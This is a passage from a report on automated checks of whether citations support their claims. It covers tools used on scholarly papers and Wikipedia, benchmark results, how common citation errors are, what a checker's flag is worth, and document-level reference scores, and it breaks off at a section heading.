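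Most checkers open only the cited source, so they would pass the government report that correctly quotes the Rivertown article. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, describe a program called LAGMiD that also checks the sources behind a cited scientific paper:

1. A language model checks whether the citing statement matches the cited paper.
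2. The program collects the papers that the cited paper itself cites, and keeps up to ten whose text is closest to the claim.
3. The language model checks whether the cited paper represents those papers fairly.
4. It combines the results into an explanation, a score for how bad the citation is, and a confidence score.

This is slow, so the researchers trained a second, much faster program, a **graph neural network**, to imitate it. The network treats papers as points and citations as lines between them, and updates its description of each paper using the papers that paper cites. During training, the language model examines only the 20% of citations the network is least certain about. Once trained, the network is about 10 times as fast as a language model that checks only the direct citation, and about 100 times as fast as one that traces the chain.

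On RED, a set of human-labelled statements and citations from journal articles, LAGMiD reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the language model alone, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. The RED test contains only 50 citations, which makes these numbers less impressive. On another test, S2ORC, LAGMiD's AUC was 0.81, but the researchers had created the "miscitations" by inserting references to collaborators' papers, to papers in the same journal and to unrelated fields. A reference to a collaborator's paper can still support its sentence, so this test measures how well a checker detects odd citing habits more than how well it detects missing support.

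Tracing the citation chain also seems to help less than one would expect from the design. When the language model was used alone, following the cited paper's own references raised its AUC on RED only from 0.836 to 0.854. Going one step further lowered it to 0.847, and another step lowered it to 0.822, perhaps because each step brings in more irrelevant papers. The method would not be able to follow the long citation chains that Greenberg and others traced by hand.

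A flag from such a program is also ambiguous, because the writer may have misreported the source or the source may have misreported its own evidence. The language model's explanation could show which happened, but the fast network returns only a score.

### General models in Wikipedia volunteers' tools

Wikipedia's volunteers use a simpler method and prompt a general language model. *AI Source Verification*, by Alaexis, describes their tool. When an editor clicks a citation, the tool downloads the source, cuts it off at 12,000 characters, and sends it to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or a free open model. The model returns "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported", with an explanation.

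The summary of the volunteer's benchmark on Wikimedia Phabricator gives the best model, Claude, a "specificity (true negative rate) of ~70%" and "less than 15% of false positives". These figures are easy to misread. Specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly calls negative, and the false-positive rate is the share that it wrongly calls positive. The two add up to 100 per cent, so a specificity of about 70 per cent means a false-positive rate of about 30 per cent, not 15.

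According to the tool's own page, it catches about 70 per cent of the citations that don't support their claims (this report's term for that figure is recall) and wrongly flags fewer than 15 per cent of those that do. The summary apparently treated "supported" as the positive result for specificity but "flagged" as the positive result for false positives.

The recall figure is probably imprecise. The volunteer had earlier mentioned a collection of about 100 checks, and reports that roughly one check in 20 to 50 finds a real fault. At that rate, 100 checks would include two to five faulty citations, so a single miss would change the recall a lot. According to the page, most of the tool's flags will be false alarms, for reasons given in the next section.

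A general model can still find errors that many people have overlooked. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reproduces an AI model's report on the article about the video game *Terraria*, written the day the article appeared on Wikipedia's front page. The article cited two sources for its claim that the game had sold over 64 million copies. One was about another game, *The Witcher 3*, and the other was a list of best-selling games that didn't support the claim. The model found a statement from *Terraria*'s developer that supported the figure.

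### Typical errors

The Wikimedia researcher tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a modest general model with 20 billion parameters, on 37 claims by newcomers. It was good at recognising unsupported claims but rejected or downgraded five supported ones. Judging by the larger sample the claims came from, only about 14 of the 37 were fully supported, so the model may have been wrong about a third of those. This is only a rough indication because the trial covered so few claims.

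Two of the five errors came from minor details that hardly any editor would question: Sabrina Carpenter's nationality and the name of a character's father. Much larger models make the same kind of error. Reviewers complained that RefVerifier often answered "partially supported" because of small differences in terminology, and one reviewer would have accepted about a third of the citations it rated that way. The model is applying the instruction literally, so it may help to specify which part of the sentence the citation is meant to support.

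In the two errors caused by missing dates, the model made a wrong assumption and judged the claim on that basis instead of reporting that the date was missing. This is easy to fix because the program that cleans the page can usually extract the date and pass it on separately.

**Matching topics.** Some models err in the other direction and accept a source because it is about the right subject, as Huang and colleagues' Qwen model did before training. The *Terraria* citations show how this can happen, since a page about another game's sales of 60 million closely resembles a source for 64 million. Long sentences increase the risk because, as *Understanding before verifying* points out, a classifier may give too much weight to one of several statements, so its verdict reflects only part of the claim.

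**Incomplete sources.** The volunteer's tool has failed on a long report that was apparently too big for the model's input, although by the volunteer's estimate it should have fitted. An editor can see that sort of failure, but a cut-off source usually produces a normal verdict with no warning.

When gpt-oss-20B rejected a claim, its confidence figure seemed to express how sure it was of the rejection, although the number was meant to run from no support to full support. Sorting claims by this number would therefore put the most clearly unsupported ones beside the best-supported ones. The researcher suggests asking only for the degree of support and working out the verdict from that. The figures would still need testing. A confidence of 80 per cent is useful only if about 80 per cent of such verdicts are right, and 37 claims are far too few to check this.

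### Newer models on citations written by people

Many tests of checkers use claims or errors that language models made up, which tend to be easier than real ones. Two studies from 2026 tried newer models on citations that people had written. *Understanding before verifying* gives these average F1 scores on its 144 test citations, with each model in its best automated setting:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
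| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.63 |
| Longformer-large, the best of nine fine-tuned classifiers | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.36 |

Five of the nine general models beat every fine-tuned classifier without any training on the task, but the other four did worse than every classifier. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it does on this task. DeepSeek V4 Pro is much larger than GPT-5 nano but scored about half as high. How a model interprets the instructions, especially where it draws the line between a minor and a major error, may matter more than how much it knows. The two GPT models may have had an advantage, because GPT-5 mini had rewritten the claims and selected the evidence.

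In Mocan and colleagues' test on 100 biomedical citations, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 73 per cent of the time when given the passages that annotators had chosen. Smaller GPT models were right 59 to 65 per cent of the time, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, 64 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 72 per cent with both the least and the most reasoning.

Neither study included the strongest general models of late 2026. Those would probably do better, but it is hard to know how much better on this material. The biomedical labels come from Sarol and colleagues' students, who often disagreed about them during training. Even a perfect checker would be marked wrong wherever the students made a mistake or judged a borderline case differently. Testing better models will require more reliable labels, ideally with several experts judging each citation and a record of the cases on which they could not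 agree.

### Which checker suits which user

| Design | Cost or speed | Test result | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDE | A small model reads every passage | 90% precision at 15% recall | The best passage and a suggested replacement |
| MiniCheck | 1/400 of the cost of GPT-4 | Equal to GPT-4, mostly on machine-written claims | A score |
| LAGMiD | 10 times as fast as a language model | AUC of 0.96 on 50 citations | A score |
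| RefVerifier | 11 minutes per manuscript | 71% agreement on four verdicts | A verdict, an explanation and the highlighted passage |
| Volunteers' tool | One request per click | About 70% recall, under 15% of sound citations flagged | A verdict and an explanation |

The test results are not comparable, because each comes from different material.

An editor who doubts a particular citation should use a general model, because the cost of one request hardly matters and the model's explanation shows at once whether it flagged something trivial. Every support checker should also quote the passage it relied on, since checking a quotation takes seconds. But if the source doesn't cover the claim, no passage can settle the matter. The tool can only show the closest passage it found, and the editor has to trust its search or read the source.

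A journal could reasonably use a tool like RefVerifier to help reviewers. The checks are cheap. *Understanding before verifying* puts the cost of its procedure at 1.1 to 1.2 cents per citation, most of it for searching the cited paper, so a manuscript with 60 citations would cost about 70 cents. Reviewers' time is worth far more, and a tool that wrongly flags one in five sound citations could waste a lot of it. A journal could reduce the waste by checking only the citations behind a paper's main conclusions and figures.

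Checking ten million citations at 1.2 cents each would cost $120,000, so a scan that large needs a cheaper first step. A small model could rank all the citations and a general model could then check the most doubtful, which is roughly how Petroni and colleagues meant people to use SIDE's scores. For scientific papers, a network like LAGMiD's could do the ranking, but it needs a map of which papers cite which, and no such map covers most of the newspapers and web pages that Wikipedia cites. In either case, the second step can't catch bad citations that the first one misses. At the cut-off where 90 per cent of SIDE's flags were right, it left 85 per cent of the tagged citations unflagged.

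## How often citations fail, and what an alarm is worth

A support checker can be right about nine citations in ten and still raise mostly false alarms if few of the citations are faulty. The share of citations that are faulty is called the **base rate**. Researchers have measured it mainly in medical journals, by reading the cited papers.

### One medical citation in six

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations. A "quotation" in this research is any statement with a reference attached, even if it repeats none of the source's words. On average, 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way, and 8.0 per cent had major errors. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and neither rate rose or fell over that period. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so we can infer almost nothing from the flat trend about papers written with AI.

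In 2015 the same two researchers had put the total at 25.4 per cent. Almost all of the drop since then comes from a change in method rather than an improvement in citation accuracy. When they applied the new method to the 28 studies in their older review, they got a rate of 17.0 per cent.

The new method follows an objection that Mogull raised in 2017. Most of the original studies picked references from a paper's reference list, counted the faulty statements attached to them, and divided by the number of references. But papers often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose a paper cites 100 references in 166 statements, and 24 of those statements are wrong. Dividing by the number of references gives an error rate of 24 per cent, but only 24 of the 166 statements, or 14.5 per cent, are wrong.

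Those are roughly the real proportions. The 15 studies in Mogull's main analysis found 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 24.1 per cent. Four of them also counted quotations and found an average of 1.66 per reference. Mogull used that average to estimate the number of quotations in ten others, which brought the total to 5,535 quotations and the error rate to 14.5 per cent. Mogull also removed indirect citations from the error count where the data allowed, whereas Baethge and Jergas left them in.

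Mogull's correction may lower the error rate too much. Four of the ten studies recorded only the most serious error for each reference. If a paper misreported the same source twice, those studies left out the second error, but Mogull's denominator includes both statements. Another study, of eye journals, reported only the first statement attached to each reference. If it judged no others, its original rate of 25 per cent was already a true percentage, and the recalculation needlessly cut it to 15. Mogull suspects that the final figure is slightly too high because recording only the worst error exaggerates the problem, but that concern applies more to the old denominator, which counted references, than to the new one, which counts statements.

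Baethge and Jergas found an average error rate of 12.7 per cent in studies whose number of quotations they had to estimate, and 21.5 per cent in studies that supplied enough data. The two groups may differ in other ways too. One in six seems a reasonable working figure, but the gap is another reason to think the true rate could well be a little higher.

The average error rate is a poor guide to any particular journal. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak.

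### Other fields, and what the cited authors think

Smith and Cumberledge found an error rate of 25 per cent in *Science*, *Nature* and three other leading general journals. About half of the errors fell into their unusual category for claims that no outside source could back. The rest of the 25 per cent was 8.5 per cent with no support and 3.6 per cent with partial support, according to Times Higher Education. By the usual definitions, then, the error rate was about 12 per cent, lower than the medical average.

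*The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 9.5 per cent of citing claims completely mischaracterised the research they cited. One such claim, about the harm done by offline bullying, cited a study that had measured only cyberbullying. The coders used a milder category for claims that were nearly right, such as one about Chinese people that cited a study of people of Asian descent in general.

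Outsiders judged the citations in all these studies. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked the cited authors instead. Each of 2,648 researchers saw a paragraph from someone else's paper that cited their own work, and 16.6 per cent thought the citation was not appropriate. Differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that much of the variation between earlier studies comes from their methods.

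Authors know their own papers better than any annotator, though they may also be oversensitive about them. A bigger worry is that only about 2 per cent of the researchers' 127,928 invitations led to a response. The researchers blame spam filters for much of this. If authors with a grievance were more likely to reply, the reported rate of citation errors is too high.

| Material | Any error | No support at all |
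|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 46 studies (Baethge and Jergas) | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Medicine, 15 studies (Mogull) | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Five general science journals (Smith and Cumberledge) | 25%, or 12% without the unusual category | 8.5% |
| Psychology (Cobb and colleagues) | – | 9.5% |
| All fields, judged by the cited authors (Wakeling and colleagues) | 16.6% | 8.1% |

The last column combines slightly different labels. For Mogull, it shows major errors. For the survey of authors, it adds the 6.5 per cent who called their article unrelated to the statement and the 1.6 per cent who said it contradicted the statement. The figures are still surprisingly close. This must be partly luck, since single studies vary so much, but about one citation in twelve seems to have no support in the cited paper.

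The totals agree less well because they depend on how people treat partial support. In the survey, 29.5 per cent of the authors chose "partially supports". Counting those answers as errors would raise the error rate from 16.6 to 37.6 per cent. Of the authors who thought the citing paper oversimplified their work, 43.7 per cent still considered the citation appropriate.

Wakeling and colleagues also accidentally provide an example of a citation error. They cite Mogull for the observation that some studies count the articles with at least one error, but Mogull's recalculation divides the number of errors by the number of references. This would probably count as a minor error, because their broader point that the choice of denominator can inflate the rate is still right.

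Rates are much higher in studies that follow a single cited paper. Wakeling and colleagues mention one study of a commentary that criticised a scale for rating medical studies, where 98 per cent of the indirect quotations presented the commentary as supporting the scale. Researchers tend to pick such papers because they have already noticed people misquoting them. Both medical meta-analyses left these studies out of their main estimates for that reason or a similar one.

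Most citation errors remain uncorrected after publication. Only 11.3 per cent of the surveyed authors had ever acted on an inappropriate citation of their work, such as by writing to the citing authors or the journal. Another 46.4 per cent had noticed one but done nothing.

### Fifty-one new claims on Wikipedia

For Wikipedia the evidence is much thinner. The researcher writing on Wikimedia Phabricator read the first 51 claims in the sample of December 2025 edits and compared each with its source:

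| Verdict | Share of the 51 claims |
|---|---|
| Source fully supports the claim | About 30% |
| Source partly supports it | About 25% |
| Source does not support it | About 25% |
| Source not in English | About 10% |
| Paywall, dead link or broken page | About 10% |

About three in ten of the claims whose sources the researcher could read in English had no support. Many of the partly supported ones lacked only a minor detail, and the researcher thought that most of them were probably true.

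These figures can't be applied to Wikipedia as a whole. The researcher had sorted the sample by experience, so all 51 claims came from people with fewer than ten edits. The claims were also new. Other editors remove some bad additions within days, and the researcher had not yet recorded which edits had been removed. One person made all the judgements, with a strict rule against claims that looked like the editor's own conclusion. The sample is also small, so 13 unsupported claims out of 51 would be compatible with a true rate of about 16 to 39 per cent.

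The volunteer who builds checking tools has a separate collection of test claims, of which far fewer are unsupported. The researcher thinks the rate in that collection is likely to be much closer to the general rate. The volunteer informally estimates that 2 to 5 per cent of the tool's checks find a real fault. One would expect a large gap between newcomers' fresh edits and established text.

### Articles flagged as AI-written

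Wiki Education brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, and about 19 per cent of new active editors on the English edition come through its programmes. Its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published on 29 January 2026, describes the results of checking every article created through those programmes since 2022 with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles, none of them from before ChatGPT launched. About half the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles. Over two-thirds of these failed verification. Only 7 per cent, about 12 articles, had invented sources, which was the problem the staff had expected.

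That last figure can't be compared directly with the medical rates, because it counts articles rather than statements, and an article may fail because of one bad sentence. If 8 per cent of citations had no support and the errors fell at random, 57 per cent of articles with ten citations would contain at least one unsupported citation. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* also reports, without giving a number, that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles, which is more telling.

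The staff did not review the 2,900 articles that Pangram had passed, so nobody knows how many of them contain a failed citation, or how much worse the flagged articles are. Across the whole collection, at least 119 of the 3,078 articles, or about 4 per cent, contained a failed citation.

Pangram's own mistakes add to the uncertainty. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts of published papers. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the texts that AI had only lightly edited. When AI rewrites were run through software that disguises their origin, more than 96 per cent got past both Pangram and a rival, GPTZero. Wiki Education had better results with light editing, as Pangram never flagged the smallest corrections made with Grammarly, a writing assistant. If some flagged articles were still human work with light editing, the failure rate for text drafted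 by a chatbot would probably be higher than two-thirds. Disguised chatbot text may be just as unreliable, and it would be among the unflagged articles, which nobody read.

Six months later, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reported that Pangram was flagging just over 10 per cent of the content student editors added, down from a peak in spring 2025. This is a share of each term's content, so it doesn't conflict with the 178 articles out of four years' work. In the meantime, the organisation had trained participants and emailed those whose text Pangram flagged. It credits these measures for the fall, which is plausible, but it also admits that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Part of the fall may therefore come from students learning to hide their use of chatbots rather than stopping.

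According to the update, Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the sources, not as proof that AI wrote the text. Staff take flagged text out of live articles and ask the student to quote, for each claim, the paragraph of the source that backs it. If the student can do so, the text may go back into the article.

### What a flag is worth

Take an imaginary support checker that flags 80 per cent of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of supported ones. Its precision depends on the base rate:

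precision = (0.8 × base rate) ÷ (0.8 × base rate + 0.1 × (1 − base rate))

For 1,000 citations, this gives:

| Base rate | Faulty citations flagged | Sound citations flagged | Precision | Faulty share of what it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 1% |
| 15% | 120 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 59% | 4% |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% | 18% |

The checker is the same in every row. When 5 per cent of citations are faulty, it raises more than twice as many false alarms as correct ones, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the much larger number of sound citations.

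Using odds makes this calculation easier to do in one's head. The checker flags 80 per cent of faulty citations and 10 per cent of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a citation is faulty by eight. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 19 and become 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 per cent.

This explains why most flags from the Wikipedia volunteers' tool are false alarms. Given the error rates on the tool's page and the volunteer's estimate of how rare faults are, only about 9 to 20 per cent of its flags would be right.

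It also shows that developers should reduce false alarms before improving recall. At a base rate of 5 per cent, raising the imaginary checker's recall from 80 to 100 per cent would lift its precision only from 30 to 34 per cent, while halving its false alarms would lift it to 46 per cent. Developers who test on material that is half faulty, as many do, will see a precision of 89 per cent, far higher than the tool would achieve on ordinary text.

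As the last column of the table shows, a citation that passes the checker in ordinary text is almost certainly fine. But when half the citations in a batch are bad, nearly one in five that pass are also bad, so passing the check is not enough reason to keep the text.

The calculation assumes that the checker's two error rates are the same for every text, but long sentences and long sources, for instance, cause more false alarms. The base rate also depends on what counts as a fault. If only major errors count, about 8 per cent of medical citations are faulty and 41 per cent of flags would be right. If minor errors count too, the figures are 17 and 62 per cent, though the second assumes that the checker catches minor errors equally well, which it probably doesn't. Before using a checker on a new kind of document, it is worth reading a hundred or so randomly chosen citations by hand to get at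 least a rough base rate.

### Reviewers, newcomers and tags

On Wikimedia Phabricator, the researcher and the volunteer discuss three uses for a flag on Wikipedia: helping experienced editors choose which recent edits to review, warning newcomers about a citation they have just added, and having a bot tag the article. A false alarm has different consequences in each case.

Reviewers can tolerate low precision. At a base rate of 5 per cent, a reviewer has to read about 20 sources to find one fault when picking citations at random, but only three or four when reading flagged ones. Most of the flags are wrong, but the reviewer has saved more than 80 per cent of the work, and no one else sees the false alarms. A Wikimedia Foundation colleague told the researcher that checking references is among the slowest parts of reviewing, especially for drafts of new articles.

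The queue would be long, however. The researcher estimates that a program could assess about 40,000 newly cited edits a month on English Wikipedia. With one citation per edit and a base rate of 5 per cent, the imaginary checker would flag 5,400 edits, 3,800 of them wrongly. Reviewers would do better to start at the top of a ranked list and stop when they run out of time. They could also begin with edits by newcomers, where the first 51 claims suggest a much higher base rate. But reviewers might stop looking at unflagged edits, and the 10 faulty citations in every 1,000 that the checker misses would then be less likely to be found than they are now.

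Warnings would be right more often for newcomers. If about 31 per cent of their readable citations have no support, as in the researcher's small sample, 78 per cent of warnings would be right. A newcomer who has just read the source can also check a warning faster than anyone else.

The volunteer worries that a beginner who did everything properly may get a false warning and leave. The trial of Reference Check, reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, is only partly reassuring. That prompt led to more references and fewer reverts, and drove away relatively few people, but it points out that a reference is missing, which the newcomer can see is true. A warning that the source doesn't back the text in effect accuses the newcomer of misreading it, and about one in five of these warnings would be false. Wiki Education's request that the newcomer point to the supporting passage seems a better model,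 because it doesn't announce a verdict. Someone who has the passage can answer in a few seconds, while someone who copied the sentence from a chatbot will have trouble finding it, but the program should never block the edit in either case.

Automatic tagging is the hardest to justify, because every reader can see a "failed verification" tag and it stays until somebody opens the source and removes it. At a base rate of 5 per cent, 70 per cent of the imaginary checker's tags would be wrong. For nine in ten tags to be right, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 200 sound citations, about a twentieth of the 10 per cent rate assumed here, while still catching 80 per cent of the bad ones.

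A bot that used the milder "verification needed" tag would still add thousands of requests a month to a backlog that volunteers already can't clear. Tagging makes more sense for batches with a very high base rate, such as articles that a detector has flagged as AI-written. But if nearly every cited sentence in an article is unsupported, Wiki Education's practice of removing the text until its author can vouch for it is quicker than tagging each sentence.

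Journals can ask a manuscript's author to answer the flags, which Wikipedia mostly can't do, because the author is still available and wants to be published. In a medical manuscript with 60 citations, about 10 would be faulty at the average rate. The hypothetical checker would flag 8 of those and 5 sound ones. Thirteen flags would add unwelcome work for an unpaid reviewer, but the author could answer them in an afternoon, before the manuscript goes out for review. Jergas and Baethge suggested in 2015 that authors should declare that they have checked the material they cite. An author who hasn't read the sources could sign that declaration more easily than they could produce a supporting passage for each of the 13 flagged citations.

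## Scoring a whole document

Someone choosing among thousands of documents can't read a verdict on every sentence, so they need a few numbers for each document. The simplest in use is the reference need score, which Wikimedia's program calculates from its sentence verdicts.

### The reference need score

reference need = U ÷ (C + U)

A document's score is U ÷ (C + U), where C is the number of sentences with a citation and U is the number of uncited sentences that the classifier judges to need one. A lower score is better. An article with 40 cited sentences and 10 uncited sentences judged to need a citation scores 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20.

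This formula assumes that every cited sentence needed its citation. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version that also ran the classifier on cited sentences and left out those classified as not needing a citation. Leaving out 8 of the 40 cited sentences would make the score 10 ÷ 42, or 0.24.

"Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia" scores an article by the percentage of sentences needing a citation that lack one. It follows 20,000 random English Wikipedia articles and the 10,000 most viewed ones from 2010 to 2020, through about 27 million revisions. The average score fell by about 20 percentage points in both groups. By the end, more than 60 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation had one.

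The score's trend is more trustworthy than its level because the same network scored every year. That network, from 2019, recognised only 40 per cent of the cited English sentences in a later test. Editors can also lower the score by deleting unsourced sentences, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that they found more sources.

The score also depends on the article's language, so comparing scores across languages is a bad idea. When Baigutanova and colleagues tested the program that Wikimedia now uses, it flagged about 39 per cent of the uncited sentences in featured articles. At that rate, an English featured article with citations on 57 per cent of its sentences would score about 0.23. A German one with citations on 23 per cent would score about 0.57, even if all its sources were listed at the end.

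A worse problem is that the score doesn't depend on what the sources contain. If someone replaced all 40 citations in the example with links to irrelevant pages, the score would still be 0.20. Adding irrelevant links to the other 10 sentences would bring it to a perfect 0. A writer could also halve the score from 0.20 to 0.10 by adding 50 easy facts with citations and leaving the same 10 sentences uncited.

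### Scoring the sources separately

The 2023 study's second measure, reference risk, is roughly the share of an article's citations that point to sources Wikipedia's editors have rejected. The editors keep a "perennial sources" list of websites whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. Baigutanova and colleagues counted only citations to websites in the list's two worst categories, "deprecated" and "blacklisted", which then contained 54 websites.

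Reference risk stayed below 1 per cent throughout the decade. That is a minimum, since most bad websites never get onto the list of unacceptable sources. The list seems to have helped. Once editors classified a source as unacceptable, the median lifespan of new links to it fell by more than two-thirds.

A topic can score high on one measure and low on the other. Articles on mathematics and physics had high reference need but low risk, perhaps because formulas replace some footnotes. Biographies had comparatively few missing citations but some of the highest risk scores.

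Judgements of reliability also vary between communities. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that the Russian edition often cites lenta.ru, a newspaper that the English edition has blacklisted. Even the English list, by then 1,156 websites long, included sources cited in only 22.9 per cent of English articles.

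Programs can estimate the reliability of unlisted websites. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) predicts a website's reliability category from Wikipedia's editing history, including how long links to the website survive. The average F1 was about 0.80 in the largest languages and 0.65 in mid-sized ones. This method can't help with a website that nobody has cited on Wikipedia yet.

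*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) instead uses a language model to check a site's articles against web searches, and gives more weight to recent articles. Its ratings matched a rating website's judgement of factuality for 95 per cent of 300 sites. Asking a model to rate a site by name works less well. In audits the paper cites, such ratings correlated only moderately with experts' (about 0.50) and favoured left-leaning sites.

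A source score should also show how many sources have no rating. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports separate rates for credible and low-credibility sources but excludes unrated websites from both. An answer with one credible source and nine unrated ones could then look perfectly sourced.

A source can have a perfect reliability score and still not support the claim it is cited for. The opening sentence would misreport the Rivertown study even if the journal that published the study were excellent.

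### A profile of the Rivertown paragraph

A fuller profile has at least four parts. The last column shows what would change if source [1] were behind a paywall.

| Part | Rivertown paragraph | With [1] behind a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Needed citations present | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Evidence types | 1 study, 1 expert, 1 anecdote, 1 unsourced fact | The same |
| Checked citations that support their claims | 0 of 1 fully, 1 of 1 partly | None checked |
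| Citations that could not be checked | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The first row uses Wikipedia's criteria and corresponds to a reference need score of 0.75. The row would be 1 of 3 by a newspaper's standards, because the mother's story would not need a citation. Counts are less misleading than percentages when the numbers are this small.

Combining citation coverage and citation accuracy into one score would hide important differences between documents. Suppose one report has 90 per cent of the citations it needs, but only half of them support their claims. Another has half the citations it needs, and 90 per cent of them support their claims. Both average 70 per cent. The first report's problem is more urgent because its faulty claims look well supported, and the writer has to correct or remove them. The second report needs more sources, but readers can see where they are missing.

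Idahl and colleagues similarly argue against single quality scores for training data. They examined documents that another program had sorted into five quality tiers and found marketing copy and incomplete texts even in the top tier.

Citations that nobody could check need their own row because they can change the conclusion. Suppose a document has 40 citations, a checker can open only 24 of the sources, and 18 of those support their claims. The support rate among the checked citations is 75 per cent, but the rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent, depending on the other 16.

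### What a program can tell from the text alone

A program that reads only the document can fill in the first two rows of the profile. It can count citations, find sentences that probably need one and label the evidence. It can also detect vague phrases such as "studies show", or a number in the introduction that contradicts one in a table.

The other two rows require opening sources. From the text alone, a program can't tell a misreported or invented study from a sound one.

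A large language model is a partial exception, because it may detect that a document misquotes a famous paper from its training data. But that data will contain much less about an obscure report, and a confident answer may be a guess. It is safer to treat a misquotation flagged this way as a reason to open the source.

### Language models with a written rubric

Many projects have language models score web pages using a rubric, or set of written scoring instructions, but few of these rubrics include a criterion for cited evidence. Among those used to rate training data, Idahl and colleagues' 18 properties and the five dimensions in *Introspective X Training* both omit it. *Meta-rater* (2025) covers professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

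The closest match is a rater of web pages that AI answers cite, described by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*. One of its eight criteria is "Factual Accuracy & Citations", with these scores:

- **5**: the page cites primary sources, such as government or scientific ones
- **4**: the page agrees with the consensus and cites secondary sources, such as news reports
- **3**: the claims are plausible, but the page "lacks evidence/links"
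- **2**: the page contains fringe theories, gaps in logic or omissions of context
- **1**: the claims are demonstrably false, dangerous or debunked

The top three scores depend largely on citations and the bottom two on truth and reasoning, so a false page full of references to scientific papers fits both 5 and 1. The worked examples given to the model add to the confusion, because in one of them a laptop review gets a 5 for its lab testing rather than for citing sources.

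On 45 pages, the model's scores for this criterion differed from the average of two graduate students' scores by 0.37 points. Jin and colleagues used the same 45 pages to choose the worked examples, so the error may be larger on new pages. Most of the systems they tested averaged between 4.0 and 4.6. If the 45 pages scored similarly, a program that always answered 4 might also have come close to the students' scores.

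In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) asked a version of Llama 2, an old model from Meta, 19 separate questions about each news article. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure". One question was whether the article "lacks citations of studies or documents to support its claims", and another was whether it lacks citations of experts. Asking separate questions is a better design because each answer concerns one thing.

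However, they didn't test whether the model answered the citation questions correctly. They combined all the answers to predict whether an article was misinformation. This gave an average F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.57 when the model judged the article directly. The model had marked cited documents as lacking in 73 per cent of the false articles that the combined answers identified, but in only 2 per cent of those they missed. False articles that appear to cite documents may therefore be the most likely to go undetected.

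Medical researchers have a much older rubric for patient information called DISCERN. According to *High tibial osteotomy*, a review of web pages about a knee operation, one of DISCERN's 16 questions is whether the sources of information are clear, scored from 1 to 5. Agreement on the total score varies. In *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, a study of diabetes websites, three raters' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.92, while ChatGPT's scores differed notably from theirs. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, a study of answers about knee pain, human raters agreed moderately on the answers from two chatbots and poorly on those from the other two.

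People may also agree less on rubric scores than on whether a page supports a claim. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' online work, two people had a kappa of 0.81 on whether web pages supported the agents' claims, but 0.64 on rubric scores. GPT-5.4's agreement with them was 0.71 on support and 0.63 on rubric scores. This is only indirect evidence because the rubric was used to score completed tasks rather than documents, but it suggests that a stronger model won't help much if the rubric is vague.

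Citations can also influence a rater without supporting anything. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls this authority bias and lists it among the known weaknesses of language models used as judges. Book references, web links and quotations from famous people may all sway a verdict. But the evidence is mixed. An experiment in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real references to the end of chatbots' answers. GPT-4o mini did not favor these answers and often marked them down for unnecessary citations. A misleading footnote in the middle of a paragraph would be harder to dismiss than a list at the end.

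Matching human ratings wouldn't remove this bias, because people have it too. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) cites an experiment in which readers found news articles with explicit citations more credible. Rubrics can have other biases. *Introspective X Training* warns that its scores may not mean the same thing in different subjects and its rubric probably rewards conventional, well-structured text.

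A better criterion would cover only what a rater can see. For example, the rater could report how many of the claims that need a source have a traceable one, choosing from "none", "some", "most", "all" and "not applicable". Someone who has opened the sources would judge separately whether they support the claims.

### Fiction, essays, news and missing links

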